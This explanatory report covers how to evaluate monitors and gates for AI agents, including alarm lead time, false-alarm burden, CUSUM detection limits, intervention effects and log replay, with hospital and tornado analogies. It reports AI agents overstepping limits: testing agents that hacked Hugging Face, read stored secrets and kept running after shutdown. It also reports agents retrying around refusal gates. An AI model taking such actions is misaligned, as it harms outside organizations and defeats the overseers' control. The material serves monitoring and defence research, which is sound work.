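A response here means the first blood culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluid order. Some decline is expected, because earlier predictions use less information. But 0.47 is no better than chance, which suggests that the model was partly detecting the suspicion of clinicians who were already treating the patient. A warning at that stage may come before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis and still give clinicians no new information. The result concerns one model and does not show how later sepsis models perform.

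The same kind of leak can improve an AI monitor's score if its input includes a user's complaint or an operator's command to stop. An evaluator can prevent this by recording when someone first reacted to the problem and scoring only the alarms that came before then. In the deletion example, if a colleague had messaged the agent at step 14 to ask why it was selecting those records, the alarm at step 15 would still have come two steps before the deletion, but one step after a person had noticed the problem.

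## False alarms and the time needed to act

A warning that comes before the harm helps only if someone can respond in time. Someone usually has to read the alarm, decide whether it is real and stop the agent. When harms are rare, most alarms are false. In the invented deployment of 100,000 runs, the monitor raises 2,156 alarms, and only 160 of them (7.4%) are on runs that would end in harm. The work of reviewing all these alarms is the monitor's *alarm burden*. At ten minutes per alarm, it takes about 359 hours, of which about 333 are spent on harmless runs.

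### Usable lead time

*Usable lead time* is the lead time minus the time needed to review the alarm, decide and act. Suppose an alarm comes at step 12 and the agent starts deleting records at step 17. If each step takes three minutes, the lead time is 15 minutes. If the review takes ten minutes and stopping the agent takes one, the usable lead time is four minutes. If each step takes one minute instead, the lead is still five steps, but the usable lead time is −6 minutes.

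Of the 120 alarms that come before the onset in the invented deployment, 100 leave enough time:

| Harmful runs | Number | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm with enough time to act | 100 | 50% |
| Alarm before the onset, but too late to act | 20 | 10% |
| Alarm at or after the onset | 40 | 20% |
| No alarm | 40 | 20% |

The company therefore spends about 3.6 hours of review for each warning it can use. If a review costs $20, each usable warning costs $431. If late alarms save nothing, the cost-loss rule implies that reviewing every alarm pays only when preventing a harm saves more than $431.

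False alarms also use up lead time, because they keep reviewers busy while other alarms wait. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty and alarms keep that reviewer busy half of the time. If the alarms arrive at random moments, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of five minutes. With 80% more alarms, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to 45 minutes. A lower threshold could therefore produce earlier alarms and still leave less time to act on them.

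Reviewing the runs with the highest estimates first shortens the wait for the runs most likely to cause harm. The 400 runs with the top rating contain more than 60% of the harms that the monitor detects but take less than a fifth of the review time. The company could also pause every flagged run until a reviewer is free. Reviewers would then no longer have to finish before the agent acts, but each of the 1,996 harmless flagged runs would be delayed by at least ten minutes.

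### Why earlier warnings cost more false alarms

Early in a run, there is little evidence of whether it will end in harm. An operator who wants earlier alarms has to accept weaker evidence, so more harmless runs will trigger alarms.

Tornado forecasters face the same choice. Harold Brooks, a scientist at the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) that forecasters who wait for more evidence issue fewer false alarms, but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Brooks thought that forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years, and that they had just raised their threshold for issuing warnings.

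The theory of *quickest change detection* shows how steep this trade-off is. It assumes that observations follow one probability distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change while keeping false alarms rare. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden developed the first theory of the worst case in 1971. His result is that the best achievable delay is roughly

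delay ≈ ln γ / D

Here γ is the average number of steps between false alarms when nothing has changed, and D is the average information that each step after the change provides, measured in *nats*. The information from an observation is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it is after the change than before, and D is the average of this value over the observations that follow the change. With 10,000 steps between false alarms and 0.5 nats per step, the best delay is ln(10,000)/0.5 = 9.21/0.5, or about 18 steps.

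Suppose an agent normally gets a permission error in 10% of its steps, but in 50% once it starts looking for a way around its restrictions. An error is five times as likely after the change, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.61. A step without an error is 0.56 times as likely, which gives a logarithm of −0.59. Half of the steps after the change have errors, so these logarithms average 0.51 nats per step.

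The *CUSUM* rule, short for "cumulative sum", comes close to the best delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review, notes that Page devised the rule heuristically and that others later proved its strong optimality properties. For this agent, it works as follows:

1. Start with a sum of zero.
2. Add 1.61 after each step with an error and subtract 0.59 after each step without one.
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
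4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches ln 10,000, or 9.21.

Before the change, the sum tends to fall by 0.37 per step, so it stays near zero apart from brief rises. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.51 per step and takes about 18 steps to reach the threshold.

The logarithm makes false alarms cheap to reduce but makes speed expensive:

| Average gap between false alarms | Best delay at 0.5 nats per step | Best delay at 1 nat per step |
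|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9 steps | 5 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 18 steps | 9 steps |
| 1,000,000 steps | 28 steps | 14 steps |

Cutting the delay from 18 steps to 9 multiplies the number of false alarms by a hundred, unless each step gives the monitor twice as much information.

The delay is measured from the change in behaviour, so the delay and the operator's response must both fit between that change and the harm. Suppose the agent's behaviour changes at step 5, it deletes the records at step 17, and the operator needs four steps to respond. That leaves the monitor eight steps to detect the change. At 0.5 nats per step, the gap between false alarms can then be only about 55 steps, so roughly three in ten harmless runs of 20 steps would raise a false alarm. The formula is only a rough guide for gaps this short.

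Lorden's result rests on several assumptions:

- The behaviour changes once, at a definite moment, and stays changed.
- Observations are independent of one another, both before and after the change.
- The monitor knows both distributions.
- The delay is for the worst case, in which the change comes at the least favourable moment. A monitor that knows when changes are likely can do better on average.
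- The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare.

Agent runs can violate most of these assumptions. Successive steps are often related, so each adds less information than the formula assumes. Nobody knows the distribution of a kind of misbehaviour that has not occurred before. An agent can also do damage in a single step with no change in behaviour beforehand, in which case the monitor has nothing to detect in advance and cannot give a warning. The formula is still useful for checking claims. If a vendor promises both fast alarms and very few false ones, the monitor must get a lot of information from each step for the promise to hold, and the vendor should be able to show where that information comes from.

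### A test on made-up text

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared this limit with real detectors of when a language model starts to *hallucinate*, or make things up. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, such as the model's word probabilities. Human annotators had marked at least one passage as made up in 943 of the 2,700 test answers.

Itkin estimated that these measurements provide about 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best possible delay would be ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The actual detectors were much slower:

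| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, judging each token separately | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear, judging each token separately | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network, which remembers earlier tokens | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets, so its average delay, which excludes misses, makes it look better than it is. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the averages were 56 to 66 tokens. The average made-up passage lasts only about 11 tokens, so even with a delay of 11.5 tokens, the reader has typically seen the whole claim by the time the alarm comes.

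These results also depend on allowing frequent false alarms. Answers average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means about one per harmless answer. If alarms were random at that rate, there would be a 33% chance of at least one in the 40 tokens after an onset, so a recall of around 30% is weak evidence of skill. Limiting false alarms to about 1% of harmless answers would require an average gap of around 10,000 tokens between them. This would double the theoretical minimum delay to 2.6 tokens and probably reduce recall.

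Itkin traced most of the gap between theory and practice to the detector's score, which condenses 33 measurements into one number and keeps only 0.78 of their 3.5 nats of information. This loss alone raises the expected delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. Recalibration hardly helps, because multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the information unchanged and isotonic regression raised it by only 12%. Recalibrating a monitor may make its probabilities much more accurate, but it is unlikely to make its alarms earlier.

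The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate of 3.5 nats assumes that the measurements follow independent bell-shaped distributions, though another method gave a similar 2.8 nats. Neighbouring tokens are also correlated, so the true minimum is probably above 1.3 tokens. All the figures come from one set of answers.

### Tornado warnings and the cost of crying wolf

False alarms can also weaken the response to later, correct ones. Some of the best-known evidence comes from the economists Simmons and Sutter, who studied US tornadoes up to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used the *false-alarm ratio*, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be false. (In the invented deployment it is 92.6%, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%.)

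With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effects of false alarms and lead time were about equally large. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties simply by trading one for the other.

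More lead time did not always help either. According to the publisher's summary of the two economists' book, *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, casualties stopped falling once lead time exceeded 15 minutes. In an earlier analysis, they found more deaths with long lead times than with no warning. People may have decided the warning was false when no tornado appeared and left shelter, or they may have used the extra time to drive away, which is more dangerous than staying at home. But the researchers did not know how the victims had died, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, so they could not tell whether the extra time had caused any of the deaths.

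The evidence on false alarms has a similar weakness, because it compares areas and does not follow individual people from a false alarm to a warning they ignored. Studies of how individuals respond have had mixed results, partly because people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Paid reviewers may also behave differently from the public, since responding is their job. An AI company would still be unwise to assume that its reviewers will examine the 2,000th alarm as carefully as the first.

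### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff have long dealt with alarms that are mostly false. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model flagged 18% of all patients, but only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of all sepsis cases were ones that the model caught and clinicians had missed. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and clinicians had noticed most of those sepsis cases without the model.

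Epic released a new version in 2022, and it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The median lead time of correct alerts ranged from about two to ten hours across the health systems. At the system with the shortest lead times, a quarter of correct alerts came less than 42 minutes before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. If staff there need an hour to examine a patient and start treatment, those alerts have no usable lead time.

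Even the 60% overstates how many patients the new version can help. The model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, and Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model could have warned of only about 42% of all cases.

The alarm burden also depends on what an evaluator counts. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 31,951 hospital stays without showing clinicians its predictions. Counting by patient, they found six false alerts for every correct one. But the model updates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour,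 counting an alert as correct if sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first figure suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, and the second is closer to what a nurse sees if every alert appears on the screen.

A hospital can reduce the burden of false alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, and the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, almost no better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts triggered mutes that blocked later alerts shortly before the sepsis. A company that mutes repeat alarms for an AI agent takes the same risk, so it should measure lead time with muting on. It could partly solve the problem by letting an alarm through during the mute if the risk estimate has risen well above its earlier level.

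### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In a separate intrusion on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems.

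The timing of these events is unusually well documented, mainly because OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August. The table lists discovery and disclosure separately because a company may know about an incident long before the public does.

| Event | Began | Discovered | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a software service inside OpenAI | 26 June | Suspicious activity on 27 June, the takeover itself on 5 July | 5 July | By 26 August |
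| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face between 11 and 16 July, by OpenAI on 20 July | Last recorded activity on 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July | Alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC | By 26 August |

It is unclear exactly when Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, puts the detection "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday 11 July, the week before.

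OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity tests. The staff on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found that agents had taken over the service. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Four days later, agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

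These alerts concerned different runs from those that attacked Hugging Face, so an evaluator who scores each run separately would not count them as early warnings. For the testing programme as a whole, the alert on 27 June had a lead time of about 14 days. That was ample time to act, and a more sensitive monitor would not have changed the decision to continue.

On 19 July, by contrast, the response was too slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, so the lead time was 2 hours and 40 minutes. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If the harm event is the reading of the secrets, the usable lead time was about −2 hours and 54 minutes.

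OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover its own agents' likely role, and did so only after the 19 July alert about other activity led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials. It then informed Hugging Face the same day and announced the incident publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026), so almost all of the delay before disclosure was in discovery. Containment took longer. OpenAI reported shutting down the family of research models mainly responsible by 23 July, but found another version running on 29 July.

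Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the early alerts and the response on 19 July.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months therefore passed between the earliest breach and its disclosure, but these dates do not show how much of that time passed before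 Anthropic discovered the breach.

### Coverage, speed and errors of live monitors

After the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's technical report describes how much the monitors should cover and how fast people should respond, but it gives no measured error rates:

| | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
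| Coverage before the attack | Mainly internal use of coding agents, less so research tests |
| Coverage goal | All work in which a model has access to tools |
| Notification goal | Within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces |
| Decision after a page for the most severe alerts | Pause the activity unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
| Share of harmful runs detected | No figure |
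| False-alarm rate | No figure |

If both steps take the full time allowed, an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That would have been fast enough on 19 July, when the secrets stayed safe for 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. It would be far too slow for a monitor that detects only the last step before harm. On 11 July, the first confirmed leak of internal data came three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face. With an hour's response time, a monitor is useful only if it detects the preparations for such a step.

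OpenAI states that its current system would have done so and would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible because agents had gained unauthorized internet access three days before the attack. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident in detail and describes using hindsight to improve how well its reviews detect this kind of behaviour, and a known attack is much easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI also tested a safeguard in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it found that this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. All of those runs were involved in the attack, so the result doesn't show how often the safeguard would raise false alarms.

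The missing false-alarm rate matters because there are so many runs to monitor. OpenAI's retrospective reviews covered millions. If a monitor raised false alarms on 0.1% of one million harmless runs, staff would receive 1,000 alerts. Investigating each for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, and staff would have to pause any run where they could not rule out a problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI could estimate the actual rate by running its monitor on harmless tests from the weeks before the attack and counting how often it would have alerted staff.

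## Whether interventions prevent harm

In the hypothetical deployment of 100,000 runs, 100 of the 200 harmful runs trigger an alarm early enough for someone to act. Harm can still occur if a reviewer misjudges the alarm and lets the run continue, or if the agent loses access to one tool but deletes the records with another. Suppose staff prevent 80 of these 100 harms.

### What counts as a prevented harm

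The *intervention success rate* is the share of harms prevented by intervention, out of those that would have happened without it. It is 80% for the runs with a usable warning and 40% for all 200 harmful runs. The second rate is lower because it includes runs where the alarm came too late or not at all, so only the first measures how well the response itself works.

The definition is causal, because it compares two possible outcomes of the same run. Let Y₀ be 1 if the run would end in harm without the intervention and 0 if it would not, and let Y₁ be the same for the run with the intervention. Then

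success rate = P(Y₁ = 0 | Y₀ = 1)

Nobody ever observes both outcomes. Once a reviewer has stopped the agent, the logs cannot show whether it would have deleted the records. The evaluator therefore has to compare runs with and without the intervention that are otherwise alike:

success rate = 1 − (harm rate with intervention / harm rate without it)

This formula assumes that the intervention never causes the harm event. If it sometimes does, the formula gives the lowest possible success rate. For example, when the harm rate falls from 30% to 6%, the intervention prevents at least 80% of the harms, but it could prevent all of them and cause new ones in other runs.

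Companies can more easily count what their staff did and how the flagged runs ended:

| Figure | Invented deployment |
|---|---|
| Alarms that staff acted on | 2,156 of 2,156, or 100% |
| Flagged runs that ended well | 2,076 of 2,156, or 96.3% |
| Harms with a usable warning that staff prevented | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| All harms that staff prevented | 80 of 200, or 40% |

The 96.3% sounds impressive, but 92.6% of the flagged runs would have ended well if nobody had acted.

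The share of dangerous actions that a guard blocks can also overstate how much harm it prevents, because the agent may find another way to do the same thing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AGENT-RISK*, with agents doing coding tasks in an isolated test environment. Without a safeguard, 34.5% of runs broke the environment's safety rules. They then added a gate that refused risky commands but let the agent try again. If every refusal had ended the run, 10.0% of runs would have broken the rules, a reduction of 71%. In live runs with the gate, 16.5% broke them, a reduction of 52%.

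### A correct estimate that looks five times too high

Suppose an estimator correctly gives each of 1,000 runs an untreated risk of 30%. Staff intervene in all of them and prevent 80% of the harms. Without intervention, 300 runs would have ended in harm, but now only 60 do, or 6%. An evaluator who compares the estimate with these outcomes will conclude that it was five times too high. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this kind of problem in medicine in 2019, in a paper called *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*

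The error becomes dangerous if developers retrain the estimator on these outcomes, because its risk estimate for such runs then falls to 6%. With an alarm threshold of 10%, the next 1,000 such runs raise no alarm, and 300 of them end in harm. Retraining on those outcomes brings the estimate back to 30%, and the cycle starts again.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed such cycles in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They show that the estimates may alternate between two values indefinitely, as in this example, or settle at a value that correctly predicts its own effect. Settling can be bad as well. Suppose that staff put in effort in proportion to the estimate, so that they prevent 80% of the harms at an estimate of 30% and 40% at an estimate of 15%:

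| Round of training | Estimate | Share of harms prevented | Harms in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 60 |
| 2 | 6% | 16% | 252 |
| 3 | 25.2% | 67% | 98 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 26% | 221 |
| After many rounds | 16.7% | 44% | 167 |

The final estimator is perfectly calibrated, because 16.7% of the runs end in harm when staff respond to its estimate of 16.7%. But that is 167 runs, compared with 60 under the original estimator, whose estimates looked badly wrong.

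Individual warning signs can become misleading in the same way. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, a score identifies a drug as dangerous and doctors take patients off it. If developers then train a new score on the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, it will underestimate the drug's danger. An estimator for AI agents could likewise underestimate the danger of a bulk-editing tool because reviewers have been stopping the dangerous runs that used it.

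Developers could include each intervention and its effect in the model, but they would first have to know that effect. They can't determine it just by comparing new data with old data, because an estimate may now look too high either because interventions succeeded or because the agent became safer.

### Misleading scores after deployment

Interventions also distort ranking measures. Suppose the company has another 1,000 runs, correctly estimated at 5% risk, in which nobody intervenes. If nobody intervened in the 30% group either, the estimator's AUROC would be 0.72. With interventions in the 30% group, 60 harms occur there and 50 in the 5% group, and the AUROC falls to 0.52. If the company withdrew the monitor because of this score, it would lose a safeguard that prevents 240 harms.

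A harmful policy can have the opposite effect and raise the AUROC, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to treat fewer end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but they also benefit more from radiotherapy. Here is a version with invented numbers and equally large groups:

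| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival if everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Six-month survival under the new policy | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The policy withholds treatment from exactly the patients whom treatment would help, and their deaths make the predictions look more accurate. An AI company would create the same problem if it withdrew human help from the runs that its monitor predicts will fail.

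According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, a change in AUROC can indicate benefit or harm, depending on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whether everybody or nobody received the treatment before deployment. They suggest that a drop in AUROC after deployment could change how we interpret the first Epic Sepsis Model's poor results, but they do not test this.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" proves that if an estimator is calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, their actions have not changed the outcomes. Suppose 30% of the runs with a risk estimate of 30% ended in harm before the company started intervening. If 30% of such runs still do, the interventions have not reduced harm overall. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature. With more features, interventions could prevent harm in some runs and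 cause it in others with the same estimate, without changing calibration.

### Learning from runs in which nobody intervenes

In *silent operation*, the monitor records its estimates and alarms but shows them to nobody. All the outcomes are then untreated, so the usual calibration checks and scores apply. Tuttle and colleagues tested the newer Epic Sepsis Model this way. The method relies on the agent, its tasks and all other safeguards staying the same once the alarms go live. While the monitor is silent, harms occur that staff could have prevented. There would be 80 of these if the invented deployment ran silently throughout. Silent operation also can't be used to measure how well interventions work, because staff don't intervene.

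Once the alarms are live, it may still be possible to evaluate the estimator on the runs in which staff did not intervene. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is valid. One sufficient condition is that, among runs with the same risk estimate, the decision to intervene is unrelated to what would happen without intervention.

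Suppose staff intervene in 800 of the 1,000 runs with an estimated 30% risk of harm. If they pick the 800 at random, about 30% of the other 200 will end in harm, and the evaluator can see that the estimate is correct. But experienced reviewers may pick the runs that look most dangerous. If the risk without intervention is 35% for the 800 and only 10% for the other 200, the correct estimate will look three times too high. The evaluator can adjust the comparison for whatever the reviewers saw, but only if somebody recorded it.

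To detect a change in risk, it is enough that the reviewers' choices always distort the harm rate by the same number of percentage points. A rise from 10% to 15% among untreated runs with a given risk estimate then means that the risk for all runs with that estimate has also risen by five points. The outcomes of treated runs cannot confirm this condition or the earlier one, because nobody knows how those runs would have ended without intervention.

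### Withholding interventions at random

*Random withholding* removes the reviewers' influence on which runs go untreated. The company might let 50 of its 1,000 flagged runs continue, chosen by lot. It should expect 15 of them to end in harm, or 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore about 17% to 43%. This is precise enough to show that the 6% harm rate in the treated runs does not reflect a bad estimator. The range for the success rate is wider than a company might like, at roughly 65% to 86%, even if chance in the treated runs' 6% is left out.

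The experiment allows about 12 harms that staff would have prevented. Halving the standard error requires four times as many withheld runs, which raises the number of these harms to about 48.

To score the estimator on the whole deployment, the evaluator leaves out the runs that received the intervention and weights the runs where it was withheld, in the same way as for cancelled runs, so each counts 20 times here. This method again fails if the company never withholds an intervention from the riskiest runs.

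Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who followed a risk model more or less closely, then made the model less accurate, especially for the patients it rated riskiest. When clinicians followed the model closely, they treated nearly all of these patients. A monitor that weighted the few untreated patients never detected the problem, even though it used each patient's true probability of treatment. A method that checked calibration at each risk level did detect it, but more slowly than when clinicians relied less on the model.

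Randomizing individual runs can also fail if staff learn from one run how to handle another. A reviewer who sees an alarm about a faulty tool may watch for the same fault in runs whose alarms the company is withholding. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a *cluster-randomized trial* the best test of a prediction model. In medicine, such a trial gives some caregivers access to the model and others not. An AI company could randomize teams or customers, but it would need more runs than if it randomized them individually, because runs from the same team or customer tend to be alike. Comparing harm before and after launch is easier, but the company may have changed the agent or its tasks in the meantime.

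### Where withholding is unacceptable

Liley and colleagues warn that people in an untreated comparison group lose the benefit of the intervention. A company should not let a dangerous run continue for the sake of measurement if it could injure someone, cause irreversible damage or harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. For example, no gain in statistical precision would have justified letting the agents that attacked Hugging Face continue.

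A company can limit withholding reviews to runs close to its alarm threshold. Under the cost-loss rule, the cost of reviewing a run at the threshold equals the expected loss the review prevents, so skipping it causes no expected net loss. But the results apply only to runs near the threshold, and measuring low risks requires large samples. At a threshold of 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 unreviewed runs ends in harm.

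Another option is to compare two interventions, such as pausing the agent and restricting its permissions, so that every flagged run gets some protection. The comparison shows which intervention leaves less harm, but not how many harms either prevents.

The safest place to measure the effect is often an isolated copy of the system, where the agent can attempt the same tasks with and without the intervention. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. It should measure the failure rate p without intervention, the share r of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the share d of successful runs that it spoils. The intervention reduces failures overall when pr is greater than (1 − p)d, or

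p > d / (r + d)

With r = 40% and d = 10%, the intervention is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than 20% of the time. If d is larger than r, the paper recommends running several attempts and choosing the best one afterwards, which is safe only if the rejected attempts have no lasting effects.

Agents' results vary from one attempt to the next, which makes r and d hard to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at every task and the intervention does nothing. Half of the tasks that fail without the intervention will succeed with it, and half of those that succeed without it will fail with it, so r and d will both be 50% in the pilot. The estimated net effect will be zero, which is correct, but these rates and the resulting threshold do not carry over to tasks with a different failure rate.

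A pilot of this size also detects only large effects. If 20 of 100 tasks succeed only with the intervention and 10 succeed only without it, the net gain is 10 tasks, with a 95% range from about −1 to 21.

### What logs reveal about a new safeguard

A company that already has logs can ask what a new safeguard would have done in past runs. AGENT-RISK is a method for working out which part of the answer the logs contain. It covers changes to an agent's safeguards, such as a *gate* that allows, refuses or stops actions based on a monitor's risk score, and changes to the agent itself. The evaluator takes the following steps:

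1. Specify the change and decide how to count a run that the new gate stops.
2. Apply the old and new rules to each logged run, up to the first step at which they differ.
3. If they never differ, use the outcome in the log.
4. If the new rule stops the run, keep any harm that came before the stop and assume none afterwards.
5. If the new rule changes the run but lets it continue, rerun it from that point or calculate the best and worst possible outcomes.

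Zhao and colleagues give the example of a run of four steps with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would stop the run at the third step, which would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only whether the run ended in harm, an evaluator can't tell whether the gate would have prevented it. In one of their tests, leaving out the timing of harm raised the lowest harm rate they could guarantee at 95% confidence from 6.4% to 15.9%.

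The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not know about the change in advance. Under these assumptions, the logs answer some questions much better than others:

| Change | What the logs establish | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter gate that ends the run | A single estimate | An assumption about what happens after a stop |
| Gate that refuses an action and lets the agent retry | Usually a range | Reruns from saved states |
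| Looser gate | Usually a range | Similar logged cases or reruns |
| New model | Outcomes only where it acts exactly like the old one | Similar logged cases or new runs |
| Agents that share a workspace | A range for their joint risk | Reruns from the saved workspace |
| Gate that the agent knows about | No reliable estimate | Live runs |

### How replay compared with live runs

Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions in two environments. In one, agents worked on a computer's command line, and harm meant breaking rules such as a ban on network access. In the other, they handled airline bookings, and harm meant changing a booking in breach of the airline's policy. The table gives the share of runs with harm:

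| Safeguard | Logs alone | Logs and reruns | Live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping gate, command line | 3.9% | not needed | 3.0% |
| Stopping gate, command line, stronger agent | 23.0–23.3% | not needed | 22.4–22.6% |
| Stopping gate, airline | 46.3% | not needed | 46.2% |
| Retry gate, command line | 2.3–42.2% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Lenient retry gate, stronger agent | 24.4–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
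| Strict retry gate, stronger agent | 10.0–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

For stopping gates, replay matched the live test to within a preset margin of three percentage points. That margin is wide for the airline gate, which lowered harm by only about five points, from 51.2%. The match also gives little evidence about what happens after a stop, because both the replay and the live test counted no harm from then on. In the first test, the gate stopped 37.2% of runs before any harm. If more than 16% of those led to harm later, for instance because a user finished the task in an unsafe way, the total would exceed 10% instead of 3.9%.

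Retry gates are harder to evaluate from the original log because it contains no refusals. Zhao and colleagues had saved the state of the test environment before each high-scoring step. They restored the state at the first action that the new gate would have refused, issued the refusal and let the agent continue. They finalized the resulting predictions before looking at the live runs.

They had also decided in advance to approve a gate only if, at 95% confidence, harm was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%. The logs alone were not enough to approve or reject either of the last two gates in the table. With reruns, the strict gate passed and the lenient one failed, as in the live runs.

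The reruns seem to understate harm slightly. Live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher in all four comparisons, one of which used a retry gate in the airline environment. The difference is probably more than chance for the two gates with the stronger agent, but it was far too small to affect the decision on the strict gate. The reruns covered about 40% of that gate's runs, and their estimate of total harm was nine points below the limit. To change the decision, they would have had to understate the harm rate in those runs by more than 20 points.

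Whether reruns take fewer agent calls than a live test depends on whether the company already has a suitable log. The reruns for these two gates took about 31,700 calls, 15% of the 204,900 in the live tests. But the researchers later calculated that a smaller live test, with about twice as many calls as the reruns, would have had a 90% chance of reaching both correct decisions. Creating the log took another 102,800 calls, so a company without a suitable one would have needed fewer calls for the smaller live test than for the log and reruns together.

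Other changes left more for new runs to settle:

- **New model:** A larger model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log gave no estimate of its harm rate.
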